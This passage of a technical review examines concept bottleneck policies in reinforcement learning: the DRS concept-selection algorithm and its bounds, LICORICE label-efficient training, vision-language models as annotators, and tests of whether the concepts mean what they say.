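The proof first shows that merging changes the estimated value of an action by at most ε / (1 − γ). The action that looks best can therefore be worse than the best action by up to twice that amount. The agent may repeat such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses gives the second factor of 1 / (1 − γ).

### Four states in a loop

In a simple example, four states numbered 1 to 4 form a loop. At each step the agent can stay where it is or move to the next state, with state 1 following state 4. Every step that starts in an odd state gives a reward of 1, and the other steps give none. With γ = 0.9, the best plan is to stay in odd states and leave even ones. An odd state is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and an even state 0.9 × 10 = 9.

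Now suppose the agent may use only one concept, either "even" or "divisible by 3".

| State | Q(stay) | Q(move) | Value with "even" | Value with "divisible by 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | | | 9.5 | 9.07 |

"Even" merges state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4. The action values within each pair are identical, so ε = 0 and the agent can act optimally. "Divisible by 3" separates state 3 and merges the other three. The agent's best policy is then to stay in state 3 and move on from the others. This is right for states 2 and 4 but wrong for state 1, because the agent leaves a state that gives a reward. The action values of states 1 and 2 differ by 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 for staying and by 9.1 − 9 = 0.1 for moving, so ε = 1.9.

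The bound on the loss for "divisible by 3" is 2 × 1.9 / 0.1² = 380, while the actual loss is 0.9 in state 1, 0.81 in state 4 and zero in the other two. No policy can earn more than 10 in this loop, so a bound of 380 is uninformative. Abel and colleagues point out that the bound becomes meaningless once it reaches 1 / (1 − γ), the highest value possible. It is therefore informative only for ε below (1 − γ) / 2, which is 0.05 here and 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

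The bound can still rank concept sets, and in the loop it ranks the two concepts correctly. But a lower ε doesn't always mean a better policy. Suppose the values of two actions are (10, 9) in one state and (5, 4) in another. The Q-distance is 5, but the first action is best in both states, so merging them doesn't make the policy worse. Two other states, with values (5.1, 5.0) and (5.0, 5.1), are only 0.1 apart, but merging them forces the wrong action in one of them. A concept set that merges only the second pair therefore has a lower abstraction error than one that merges only the first, but leads to a worse policy.

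### Selection as a problem about pairs

DRS turns the choice into an optimisation over pairs of states. Let xⱼ be 1 if the set includes concept j and 0 otherwise, and let Y(s, s′) be 1 if the set separates s from s′. The algorithm looks for the set that covers as much Q-distance as possible:

maximise Σ D(s, s′) · Y(s, s′), subject to Σⱼ xⱼ ≤ k.

A pair of states counts as separated only if at least one selected concept has a different value in each. A second condition requires the set to separate at least a share ρ of the pairs whose best actions differ. If no set of k concepts can do this, the algorithm lowers ρ in steps of 0.05 until one can.

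In the loop, four of the six pairs of states contain one odd and one even state, and each of these four has a Q-distance of 1.9. The concept "even" separates all four, for a total of 7.6. "Divisible by 3" separates state 3 from states 2 and 4, for a total of 3.8. It also separates state 3 from state 1, which adds nothing to the total. With ρ = 0.75, "divisible by 3" would also fail the second condition, because it separates only half of the pairs with different best actions.

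Finding the best set is NP-hard, even when the concept values and action values are known exactly, so no known method is fast on every problem. This hardly matters for CartPole, where there are only 220 ways to choose three of 12 concepts, but there are about 7.7 billion ways to choose 11 of 44. Even so, the search took under ten minutes in every environment tested. Most combinations of concept values never occur in play, and states with the same combination don't need separate treatment. In Pong, 200,000 steps produced only 1,951 combinations.

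The theory includes a third condition, which makes the set separate pairs in order, starting with the largest Q-distance. With this condition and ρ = 0, DRS finds the set with the lowest possible abstraction error. The developers dropped the condition in their experiments because it made the selection too cautious and lowered the reward on CartPole. They also set ρ to 0.75, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested.

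Without the ordering, the algorithm can merge the two states that are furthest apart. Suppose four states have values of 0, 3, 3 and 5 for one action and don't differ in value for any other action. One concept separates the last state from the other three, and the distances between the separated pairs add up to 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. Another concept separates the first and last states from the middle two, for a total of 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10. Without the ordering and with ρ = 0, the algorithm picks the second concept because its total is higher. This merges the states with values 0 and 5, so ε = 5, while the first concept would have given ε = 3. A builder who cares most about the worst case should compute ε for the chosen set and compare it with the result of the ordered version.

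### Selecting concepts that g predicts imperfectly

A concept can only separate two states reliably if g predicts it well. A second version, DRS-log, takes the accuracy pⱼ of each concept into account. If the true values of concept j differ between two states, the predicted values also differ when g is right in both states or wrong in both. With independent errors, this has probability

rⱼ = pⱼ² + (1 − pⱼ)².

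The degree of separation between the two states in a pair is then 1 − Πⱼ (1 − rⱼ), where the product is over the selected concepts that differ between them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which optimisation software handles more easily.

A concept with 95% accuracy separates a pair with probability 0.905, and one with 85% accuracy does so with probability 0.745. Two concepts with 85% accuracy together reach 1 − 0.255² = 0.935, which is higher than the single concept with 95% accuracy. DRS-log therefore benefits from choosing concepts that separate the same pairs, whereas the basic version's objective does not increase when a second concept separates a pair again.

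The calculation overestimates how well the concepts separate states, for two reasons. First, it counts a pair as separated even when g is wrong in both states. The predictions then differ, but each state looks like the other, so the agent may swap their actions. Even a predictor that guesses at random has r = 0.5, so ten of them would appear to separate a pair with probability 0.999. Second, the calculation assumes independent errors, which are unlikely when several concepts come from the same quantity. For example, an error about the ball's speed may make both "speed above 1" and "speed above 2" wrong. These problems are smaller for accurate predictors, so a builder should remove poorly predicted candidates before running DRS-log.

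If g's errors can occur in any state, any choice of concepts can produce the largest possible abstraction error. Suppose that, in one of the two states with the largest Q-distance, g is wrong about exactly the concepts that distinguish them. The two states then look identical, and the error reaches its maximum. With 50,000 states, this can happen even if g predicts each of these concepts correctly in 99.998% of them, because ε is defined by the worst pair of states. The agent's average reward may barely change if it rarely visits the state where g is wrong.

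### What the experiments measured

The developers tested DRS on CartPole, Pong, Boxing, a MiniGrid world with a key and a door, and Glucose, which simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. In Glucose, the agent chooses an insulin dose at each five-minute step. This is the only healthcare environment, and it involves no real patients, although the developers call it "real-world".

They compared DRS with three simpler rules, selecting a quarter of the candidates each time.

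- Random selection picks any k concepts.
- Variance selection prefers concepts that are true in close to half of all states.
- Greedy selection sorts the states by whether a concept is true, and prefers concepts for which the action values vary least within each group.

All agents learned with PPO, and each result is an average over six runs. The developers rescaled each environment's rewards to a range of 0 to 100 (the original range on CartPole, for example, was 0 to 500). The table compares DRS with the best other rule, first when f received the true concept values and then when g predicted them and the developers corrected half.

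| Environment | True concept values | Predicted values, half corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% higher | 40% higher |
| MiniGrid | 28% higher | 87% higher |
| Pong | Lower | 4% higher |
| Boxing | 5% higher | 0.5% higher |
| Glucose | 44% higher | Not tested |

With predicted values and no corrections, DRS and DRS-log each scored at least 58% higher than the other rules on CartPole and were best or close to best on MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing. On Glucose, g predicted every concept perfectly, so there was nothing to correct.

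The percentages are relative, so they can make a small difference look large. A rise from 10 to 26 and a rise from 30 to 78 are both gains of 160%. The developers also chose ρ = 0.75 by comparing several values on CartPole and MiniGrid, two of the environments in the table, while the other rules had no setting to tune. Pong, Boxing and Glucose are therefore fairer tests, and their results are more mixed. The Glucose figures are hard to reconcile, because the developers report a lead of 131% with ten concepts and 44% with a quarter of the candidates, which appear to be the same number of concepts.

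The number of concepts and the accuracy of their predictors both limited performance. On CartPole, using only two concepts capped the score at 38, and predictors with 85% accuracy capped it at 43. Three concepts with 95% accuracy reached 77 (385 of 500 points). On MiniGrid, higher accuracy mainly made training faster, while more concepts raised the final reward. On Pong and Glucose, even 95% accuracy did not produce a near-optimal reward.

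In Pong, DRS did worse than a simpler rule with true concept values but did best with predicted ones. The developers suggest that its concepts make better use of uncertainty. Leakage could also explain the reversal, because f received g's raw scores in these experiments instead of yes-or-no answers. The raw score for "ball moving right" may also indicate how fast the ball is moving, which the true value cannot. Rounding the predictions before they reach f would test this.

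### How much corrections helped

For the correction experiments, the developers deliberately used weaker agents. Outside CartPole, for example, they trained g for one pass through the data instead of 25. They then replaced a random half of the selected concepts with their true values.

The selection rule mattered more than the corrections. DRS was already ahead of the other rules before anyone corrected a concept, so the last column of the table, which compares the rules after correction, doesn't measure how much the corrections helped. On CartPole, correcting half of the concepts raised DRS's reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%.

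DRS-log sometimes did worse than DRS after corrections. DRS-log chooses concepts to suit the accuracy of g, and a correction changes that accuracy. If a person will regularly correct the concepts, DRS is the safer choice.

The developers also give a theorem that the set with the lower abstraction error earns a higher reward at every level of correction. They assume that a lower error always means a higher reward when the concepts are perfect, and that better accuracy never changes the ranking of two sets. The states with action values 0.1 apart and 5 apart contradict the first assumption, so the corrections still need to be tested.

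### Agreement with hand-picked concepts

In MiniGrid, the concepts DRS chose make sense. The agent moves by turning and stepping forward, so it needs to know which way it is facing. Of the 11 concepts DRS selected, three on average described this direction. There are only four directions, so three yes-or-no concepts are enough to identify the one the agent is facing. Variance and greedy selection chose no direction concepts.

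The developers also compared DRS with a hand-picked set, on the bird photographs instead of a game. The full data has 312 attributes, and most researchers use a hand-picked 112 of them. Photographs have no actions, so the distance between two photographs was 1 if they showed different species and 0 otherwise. DRS selected the same 112 attributes. With only 80 attributes, its accuracy was within 0.6% of the hand-picked set's.

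This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) explains that the 112 attributes are those present in at least ten species. The comparison therefore doesn't involve an expert's judgement of each attribute. Variance selection ranks rare attributes last, so it is unsurprising that it recovered the same set. Counting the pairs of species that an attribute separates also favours common attributes. An attribute found in 10 of 200 species separates 10 × 190 = 1,900 pairs, while one found in 100 separates 100 × 100 = 10,000.

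The objective also does little to narrow the choice of concepts when the list is this long. Eight yes-or-no attributes allow 256 combinations, enough in principle to separate all 200 species. Many different sets of 112 probably separate every pair, and DRS has no criterion for choosing among them. A better test would be to have several experienced players choose concepts for a game and compare their choices with the algorithm's.

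### What has to exist before selection starts

DRS comes late in the process of building a concept policy. A builder would work in this order.

1. Write a list of yes-or-no candidates. For numbers, this means choosing thresholds by hand.
2. Train an ordinary agent without concepts.
3. Record states while this agent plays, and train a network to estimate Q for every action. The developers used 200,000 steps to compute Q-distances and 10,000 to compare best actions.
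4. Obtain the value of every candidate concept in the recorded states.
5. Run DRS for several values of k.
6. Train g and then f on the selected concepts, using the sequential scheme.

The algorithm can only choose concepts from the initial list, so if the list for Pong lacks the ball's velocity, the algorithm can't add it. A builder can check for such gaps by selecting all candidates and listing the pairs of states that remain merged despite a large Q-distance. Comparing the two states in a pair may show what the list lacks. *CDE* needs no list because it uses the outlines of objects in the image as concepts, but an outline doesn't represent a relation such as "ball moving towards the paddle".

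The ordinary agent doesn't have to be very good. On MiniGrid, DRS reached the best reward even when this agent had trained for only 100,000 steps, while variance and greedy selection scored at least 18% lower however long the agent trained. In theory, if the algorithm uses the ordering condition and every estimate of Q is off by at most e, the abstraction error of the chosen set rises by at most 4e.

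A more serious problem is that DRS can select concepts the agent shouldn't rely on, because its criterion depends on the agent's own action values. If the ordinary agent follows the opponent's paddle in Pong, as the agents tested by Delfosse and colleagues did, its action values will depend on the opponent's position, and DRS may select that position as decision-relevant. Selection therefore can't replace the human check that exposed this shortcut, although it leaves fewer concepts to check.

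Obtaining the concept values takes the most work. The developers trained g on 50,000 steps of play, and a program read the concepts from the state of each game. For 228 Pong concepts, that is 11.4 million yes-or-no values. Human annotators would have to label every candidate concept, including the rejected ones, because DRS needs a concept's values before it can reject it. When labels have to come from people, a builder could apply DRS to a few thousand labelled states and then label only the selected concepts in the rest. Another option is the method of Ye and colleagues, which trains with far fewer labels.

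## Reinforcement learning: training with a few hundred labels

LICORICE (Ye et al., July 2024, revised March 2025) trains a concept policy with 300 to 5,000 concept labels, while an earlier method needed millions. It addresses two problems that make labels more expensive for an agent than for a fixed set of photographs.

One problem is that the states an agent visits change as it learns. In DoorKey, a grid world, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in the next room. An untrained agent rarely opens the door, so labels collected at the start cover few states where the door is open. As the agent improves, it spends more time in the second room, where g has hardly any labelled examples. If g makes mistakes there, f learns from wrong concepts in the states that lead to the goal.

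The other problem is that successive states are almost identical. Suppose a concept's values in neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, and this correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional frame between them. For estimating the concept's average, n consecutive frames are then equivalent to only n × (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9) independent ones, so 300 labelled frames in a row provide about as much information as 16 independent ones.

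### One round of LICORICE

LICORICE splits its annotation budget across several rounds. The first round starts with an untrained policy, and each later round starts with the policy from the round before.

1. Set aside a share of the budget for this round.
2. Run the current policy and keep each visited state with a fixed probability, until the pool holds more states than the round can label.
3. Train an ensemble, meaning several concept predictors with different random starting points, on the labels collected so far.
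4. Measure how much the ensemble disagrees about each state in the pool, and request labels for the states with the most disagreement. Repeat steps 3 and 4 in batches until the round's share is used up.
5. Train g on the labels from all rounds so far.
6. Freeze g and train f with PPO.

Step 2 thins out the near-identical states. In the example above, keeping each frame with probability 0.1 leaves an average gap of ten frames, and the correlation between neighbours in the pool falls from 0.9 to 0.47. A sample of 300 kept frames then carries about as much information as 107 independent ones, compared with 16 for 300 consecutive frames. The agent has to play about 3,000 steps to collect them, but this takes little compute in a simulator.

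Labeling in rounds deals with the changing states. Suppose a builder has 300 labels for DoorKey and splits them over three rounds. The first 100 labeled states mostly show the agent wandering in the first room. Training on these may make g good enough for f to learn to fetch the key, so the second pool contains more states with the key in hand and the door open. The third pool would then show more of the second room. But if the first policy never gets past the door, the later pools will contain nothing new to label, so a builder should check each pool for new states before paying for labels.

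Labeling in batches helps because the states with the most disagreement may resemble each other. If the ensemble's models disagree about every state with an open door, the top 100 states could all show one. After 20 such labels, the retrained models may agree about open doors, and the next batch can cover something else. Before there are any labels, disagreement reflects only the models' random starting points, so choosing the first batch at random is no worse.

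Within each round, LICORICE follows the sequential scheme that Koh and colleagues used for images. Since g is frozen while f learns, the reward cannot add task information to the concept values, as it can in the jointly trained Concept Policy Models. But f has to adapt whenever a new round changes g, because g may then predict the concepts more accurately, and therefore differently, than it did in the previous round.

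### Two formulas for disagreement

For a concept with categories, the disagreement is the share of models that do not give the most common answer:

αⱼ(s) = 1 − maxᵥ nᵥ / N,

where N is the number of models and nᵥ is the number that predict category v for concept j in state s. If three of five models predict "door open" and two predict "door closed", the score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0.

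For a concept with a numerical value, the disagreement is the variance of the predictions:

αⱼ(s) = Σᵢ (ĉᵢⱼ − c̄ⱼ)² / (N − 1),

where ĉᵢⱼ is the prediction of model i and c̄ⱼ is the average prediction. If five models put the angle of a pole at 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 degrees, the average is 3 and the variance is 4/4 = 1.

One label covers every concept in a state, so the method combines the scores of all concepts into one score for the state. With the variance formula, that score depends on the concepts' units. When measured in radians instead of degrees, the same five angles have a variance of only 0.0003, so a concept with larger numbers would determine which states to label. Rescaling the concepts first so that each has the same spread avoids this.

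The formula for categories works poorly when the categories are positions, because it ignores the distance between predictions. Suppose five models place a ball at pixels 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84. The score is 0.8 because no two agree, although all of them are nearly right. If three models predict 20 and two predict 140, the score is only 0.4, although some of them must be badly wrong. For games with positions on the screen, the variance is the better choice even if g predicts categories.

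Disagreement also doesn't measure whether a state matters for the task. The ensemble may keep disagreeing about a ball hidden behind another object, and more labels won't fix this because the image doesn't show the ball. All the models can also agree on a wrong answer because they learned from the same few labels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to models that combine neural networks with logical rules, recommends requesting labels for the most uncertain concepts but warns that a single model's uncertainty is often uninformative. Choosing a small share of each batch at random would give the builder a chance to find states where the models are confidently wrong.

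### Five environments

Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE on an image version of CartPole, two grid worlds and two Atari games. In DynamicObstacles, the second grid world, the agent must reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles. The last column of the table compares each label budget with 1 million labels, the low end of the 1 to 15 million that Concept Policy Models used, so it gives the smallest possible reduction in labels.

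| Environment | Labels for LICORICE | Reduction in labels |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images | 500 | at least 2,000-fold |
| DoorKey | 300 | at least 3,300-fold |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | at least 3,300-fold |
| Boxing | 3,000 | at least 330-fold |
| Pong | 5,000 | at least 200-fold |

One table caption in the paper gives 300 labels for Boxing. The text and another table with the same scores both give 3,000, so 300 is almost certainly a misprint.

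Ye and colleagues report that using fewer labels did not reduce performance. They express each reward as a share of the reward an agent earns when it acts on the true concepts. They also tried three simpler ways to use the same number of labels: labelling the first states the agent visits, letting an ensemble choose the states but requesting every label at the start, and requesting labels at random moments during training. When they removed the parts of LICORICE one at a time, which part mattered most depended on the environment. Someone building an agent for a new task therefore has no good reason to leave a part out in advance, especially since random thinning takes almost no extra work.

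### What a label would cost a person

Each label contains a value for every concept, so labeling takes more work than the number of labels suggests. DoorKey's 300 labels cover 12 concepts, for a total of 3,600 values. Boxing's 3,000 labels cover eight concepts, for 24,000 values, and Pong's 5,000 labels cover seven, for 35,000.

If a person needs five seconds per value, LICORICE requires five hours of labeling for DoorKey, 33 for Boxing and almost 49 for Pong. A million DoorKey labels would take over 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. LICORICE therefore makes the labeling feasible, though each Atari game still takes about a week of full-time work.

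These times are only illustrative, because no person labelled anything in the main experiments. Instead, programs read the concept values from each game's code or memory. The experiments show how many correct labels the method needs, but not how long people take to label or how often they make mistakes.

Human errors would probably matter more here than in a random sample, because the ensemble selects states that are hard for a neural network to read, and some of these, such as a ball that overlaps a paddle, are also hard for people. Thinning may also slow annotators down. In a continuous recording, they could copy the position of the door from one frame to the next, but they have to read states from different episodes from scratch.

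Concepts that describe motion amplify small errors in position. Jerk, one of the Pong concepts, equals x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁ for the positions in four frames, so an error in either middle position is multiplied by three. The paddle positions 10, 12, 16 and 23 gave a jerk of 1. If an annotator misreads the third position by one pixel, as 17 instead of 16, the jerk becomes −2. A person could hardly judge jerk by eye anyway, so it makes sense to have people mark positions and let a program compute the rest. Producing 5,000 Pong labels this way could require marking positions in as many as 20,000 frames.

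A trial with human annotators would need to record the time per label and the error rate for each concept, and compare states chosen by the ensemble with states chosen at random. If the ensemble's states take twice as long to label or produce many more errors, part of the reduction in labelling effort is lost.

Regardless of the number of labels, LICORICE does have a practical advantage in when it needs an annotator. Concept Policy Models need one throughout training, while LICORICE needs one only in the labelling phase of each round. An expert could label a batch one afternoon and return when the next policy has finished training.

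### High reward with wrong concepts in Pong

In Pong, one of the simpler ways to use the label budget reached 98% of the highest reward, but 54% of its concept predictions were wrong. LICORICE had the same problem with a smaller budget of 1,000 labels, reaching 99% of the highest reward with a concept error of 65%. Someone who chose the budget by reward alone would have stopped at 1,000 labels, with an agent whose explanations were mostly wrong.

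An agent can play well with wrong concepts in at least two ways. First, f may need only some of the concepts. If g always predicted three of the seven concepts correctly and the other four wrongly, the error would be 57%, close to the observed value, but a policy that depends only on the three correct concepts would play perfectly. In this case the builder could delete the other four, which would shorten the list and lower the error.

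The errors may instead be consistent. Suppose g adds ten pixels to every vertical position, measured downwards from the top of the screen. With the ball at 78 and the paddle at 75, it outputs 88 and 85. Both predictions are wrong, even if the measure allows an error of five pixels. But the ball is still three pixels below the paddle in these predictions, so f correctly moves the paddle down.

Corrections can then harm an agent that wins nearly every game. If a person changes the ball's position to its true value of 78 and leaves the paddle at 85, the ball appears to be seven pixels above the paddle, and f moves the paddle the wrong way. Verghese and colleagues measured the same kind of harm from accurate but partial corrections on bird photographs.

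The total error can't distinguish the two cases, so a builder should list the error for each concept and plot predicted against true values. The points lie along a line parallel to the diagonal if the predictions are off by a constant, and scatter with no clear pattern if g has not learned the concept.

### Correcting an agent trained on few labels

Categorical concepts are simple to correct because f receives only the most likely category. A person can replace "door closed" with "door open" without choosing a suitable score, which Koh and colleagues had to do for the birds.

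How much the correction helps depends on whether f was trained on true or predicted concepts. In the x-ray experiments, a model whose f had learned from true concepts did best once an expert had corrected every concept. Training an agent this way requires the true concepts for every state it visits, which again means millions of labels. LICORICE saves labels by training f on g's predictions, so f adapts to g's mistakes. This makes little difference for a concept that g usually predicts correctly. But if g gets a concept wrong half of the time, f may have learned to ignore it or to use it in a way that doesn't match its intended meaning.

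For example, suppose g confuses "door open" with "door closed" in half of all states. Training on the reward then doesn't teach f to rely on this concept, so f may learn to try the door every time. If it does, correcting the concept will change nothing. Collecting more labels for the concept and retraining f fixes this. A builder who expects people to correct the agent should therefore base the label budget on the concept error, even if the reward stopped improving at a much smaller budget.

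### GPT-4o as the annotator

Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images and text, instead of the game programs to supply the concept values for the selected states. The resulting agents reached 83% and 88% of the highest reward in the two grid worlds, but stayed below 25% in the other three environments. Ye and colleagues describe such models as effective annotators in some cases and imperfect in others.

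The pattern fits the kinds of concept involved. A grid world has few cells, and each object is clearly in one of them. CartPole requires exact angles and speeds, and the Atari games positions to within a few pixels.

Even in a grid world, small error rates add up because each label contains many values. If an annotator is right about each of 12 concepts with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, all 12 are right in about 54% of states (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). An f that needs most of the values at once will often use at least one wrong value.

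The harm done by an automatic annotator's mistakes depends on how systematic they are, as well as how many there are. If the annotator mislabels a random tenth of the states with an open door, g gets nine correct examples for every wrong one and can still learn the right answer. But g will learn the mistake if the annotator always labels an open door seen from the side as a wall. Disagreement within the ensemble won't reveal this mistake, because every model learns from the same wrong labels.

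Baghel and Chopra (2026) measured the problem more directly in *See, Symbolize, Act*. They asked three models to list the objects and their coordinates in frames from Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and compared the lists with the game's memory. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented objects, was 0.124 for GPT-4o, 0.189 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.715 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Baghel and Chopra deliberately included difficult frames, such as a ball near a corner, so scores would probably be higher in ordinary play.

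The models were also tested on choosing actions, with and without the coordinates. In Space Invaders, GPT-4o scored 130 points from the image alone, 185 with the true coordinates and 65 with its own coordinates. Each score comes from only two runs, but it is plausible that wrong coordinates can be worse than none. A concept policy doesn't receive the image, so it can't use it to compensate for wrong coordinates.

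Enlarging the images from the original Atari size of 160 × 210 pixels by a factor of four in each direction raised Claude 4 Sonnet's average F1 over the three games from 0.31 to 0.64. (Baghel and Chopra report 0.71 for the enlarged images, but their scores for the individual games, 0.52, 0.68 and 0.71, average 0.64.) Enlarging adds no information to the image, so this improvement requires no extra data and is a good first step for anyone using a model as an annotator.

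### Newer models: positions improve, motion lags

Newer models read still frames much better. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 questions about frames from ten Atari games. Twenty are about perception, such as how many fish are visible or whether the player is to the left of a target. Another 20 are about motion, such as whether a target is moving left or right, and the other 10 are about which action to take next. Each model answered every question five times.

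| Model and reasoning effort | Perception | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | 88% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 100% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4, low | 91% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 91% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low | 61% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 65% | 72% |

The questions offered a few fixed answers, and guessing between "left" and "right" is correct half the time, so the motion scores are less impressive than they look. More reasoning did not reliably help. The perception scores don't show that a model can give a ball's position to within five pixels, because none of the questions required coordinates.

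The results suggest asking a model only about still frames and computing motion from its answers. This works when objects move far enough between frames. If each position may be off by two pixels, the difference between two positions may be off by four, so the computed direction of a ball that moved three pixels could be wrong. Frames further apart in time make the movement larger relative to the error, as long as the ball doesn't bounce in between.

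Extra frames can also make a model worse at reading the current one. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, GPT-5.4 placed a blue car to the chicken's right when the car had already passed to the left. Fu and colleagues repeated questions on which models had made such spatial errors. The error persisted in 39.3% of cases when the model saw the complete history and in 10.7% when it saw only the current frame. An annotator should therefore get one frame at a time for questions about position.

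The best models in this comparison still played worse than agents trained for a single game, which ranked first in 14 of the 16 games where they were available. This supports using a general model to label concepts for an agent that then learns to play, rather than to play the game directly.

Vision-language models can also misjudge where objects are, even in simple grid worlds. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026), which uses these models to advise a learning agent, gives examples and suggests that grid images may be too rare in a model's training data for it to work with exact coordinates.

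Extra training on a particular game can remove most of these errors. In *Where It Breaks* (2026), a model adapted to Pac-Man gave the player's position correctly in all 138 observations during play, counted the visible ghosts correctly in 137, and described them all correctly in 131. It reproduced the full map without error in 18 of 20 attempts. These tests all used one familiar layout. Adapting a model also requires correctly labelled images, so it makes most sense when one annotator will serve many agents or many versions of a game.

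### Yes-or-no questions for a robot

Asking an easier question may help more than using a better model. In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to choose its next skill in four household tasks, such as heating bread or brewing coffee. They got concept labels in three steps, without human annotators.

1. A language model reads the task description and lists concepts, such as whether a door is open or an object is inside a container.
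2. GPT-5.1 looks at each recorded image and answers yes or no for every concept.
3. A linear layer on top of a fixed image network learns to predict these answers. It is the trainable part of g.

The output predictor f is a decision tree, which can also receive the concepts from the previous step. The robot doesn't need GPT-5.1 while it works. Wen and colleagues report that their method had the best overall completion rates of those they compared, with the clearest gains on the more complex tasks.

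Their robot learned from recordings in which every image came with an expert's choice of skill. The set of images was therefore fixed before labelling began, so there was no need to work in rounds, as LICORICE does. An agent that learns from rewards would need more labels from the annotator whenever it reached new kinds of state. Completion rates also can't show whether the labels are correct, for the same reason that the reward in Pong couldn't.

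Many numerical concepts can be turned into yes-or-no questions. "Is the ball above the paddle?" is easier to answer than "What is the ball's vertical position?", and the answer may be enough for f. But it loses detail, so an agent given only this answer can't determine whether it has time to reach the ball.

### Letting a model write the labelling program

A model can also write a program that reads the concepts from every frame, so the builder pays once for the program instead of once for each label. Tong, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 16 browser games, including Snake, Tetris and Flappy Bird, in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026). Each model first explored a game, then received sample frames and wrote a function that returns the positions of the relevant objects in a given frame.

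The 13 models averaged 0.46 out of 1 for reading the game, and the best scored 0.53. The score also covers a second program, which answers questions such as where the nearest obstacle is. Puzzle games were the hardest, averaging 0.37. Many of the models were small or fast versions, so larger ones might do better, but none of those tested could replace an annotator without supervision.

A program's labelling errors are easier to correct than an annotator's, though. If the program looks for a white ball and the ball turns red after a bonus, it fails in every frame where the ball is red. A programmer who sees a few of these frames can find the line responsible and correct all the labels at once.

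The same approach can handle relations between objects. *GRAIL* (2026) has a language model write functions for concepts such as "left", whose meaning can differ between games. Previously, a person had to write such functions for each environment.

As with molecular descriptors, there is no need to train g if a program is accurate in every state. Training g is still useful if the program is too slow to run at every step, or if the program works only in a simulator and the agent will later have to rely on a camera.

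### Dividing the work between people and models

LICORICE requests labels for all of a state's concepts at once. Even if the ensemble agrees on nine of the 12 DoorKey concepts, the annotator still labels all 12. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) instead requests a label for one concept of one example at a time. The method scores a language model's answers, but the same idea would work for an agent.

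One of its selection rules combines the uncertainty about a concept with the concept's influence on the output. In simplified form, suppose "key position" has an uncertainty of 0.2 and an influence of 0.1, while "door open" has an uncertainty of 0.1 and an influence of 0.5. The products are 0.02 and 0.05, so the rule would select "door open" for labeling, even though its uncertainty is lower. This would address the weakness that disagreement doesn't reflect how much a concept matters for the task. For an agent, however, the influence has to be computed from the current policy, which may not yet have learned to use the door.

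If only three of the 12 concepts need an answer for each state, 300 DoorKey states require 900 values instead of 3,600. Annotation time will fall by less than three quarters, because the annotator still has to look at each image and find the objects.

Dropping some concepts reduces the labeling work further. A builder could run the selection method from the previous section (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026, *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*) on the labels from an early round, then request labels only for the selected concepts in later rounds. The early policy may not have reached every important state, so the builder should keep a concept such as "door open" until the agent has encountered some open doors.

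People can also check a model's labels instead of labeling from scratch. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) does this for image classifiers, starting with labels from a vision-language model and asking people about individual uncertain concepts. For an agent, the work could proceed as follows.

1. Have a person label about 50 states from different stages of training.
2. Have the model label the same states, and compute its accuracy for each concept separately.
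3. Let the model label the concepts on which it is accurate enough, and people the rest.
4. Repeat the comparison in every round with newly visited states.

Comparing labels on 50 states gives only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy. If the model is right in 45, its estimated accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of about four percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 82% or 98%. That is precise enough to reject a concept that the model labels with only 60% accuracy, but not to tell a good annotator from an excellent one. For rare concepts, the 50 states should include extra positive examples, because if a concept occurs in 2% of states, a model that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time.

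When the labels remain unreliable, a builder can also use them without making the policy depend on them. *CDE* trains its agent to reconstruct concepts supplied by a vision-language model and gives it an extra reward based on the accuracy of the reconstruction, which guides exploration towards relevant objects. The agent coped with noisy concepts in five simulated manipulation tasks, and a real robot arm succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task. But because the concepts are no longer a bottleneck, correcting one while the agent is running does not change its action.

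## Testing whether the concepts mean what they say

An agent can win at Pong while most of its predicted concepts are wrong, so a builder has to test the concepts separately from task performance. Six checks cover most of the ways the concepts can fail.

| Check | Graph | Table | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Compare g with exact labels on new graphs, including larger ones | Compare g with expert labels on recent rows | Compare g with true concepts in states the finished policy visits |
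| Leakage | Round each node's code before averaging | Round the concept scores | Round the scores and replay from the same starting states |
| Completeness | Predict the class from counts of true concepts | Predict the target from true concepts | Train a policy on true concepts |
| Interventions | Enter true and false values for a motif | Enter true and false values for a row | Hold a concept at one value for a whole rollout |
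| Removal | Blank one concept, then delete its motif from the graph | Blank one concept, then retrain f without it | Blank one concept and compare rewards |
| Users | Chemists judge molecules with and without concepts | Loan officers judge applications with and without them | Operators decide when to override the agent |

### Accuracy on the data met in use

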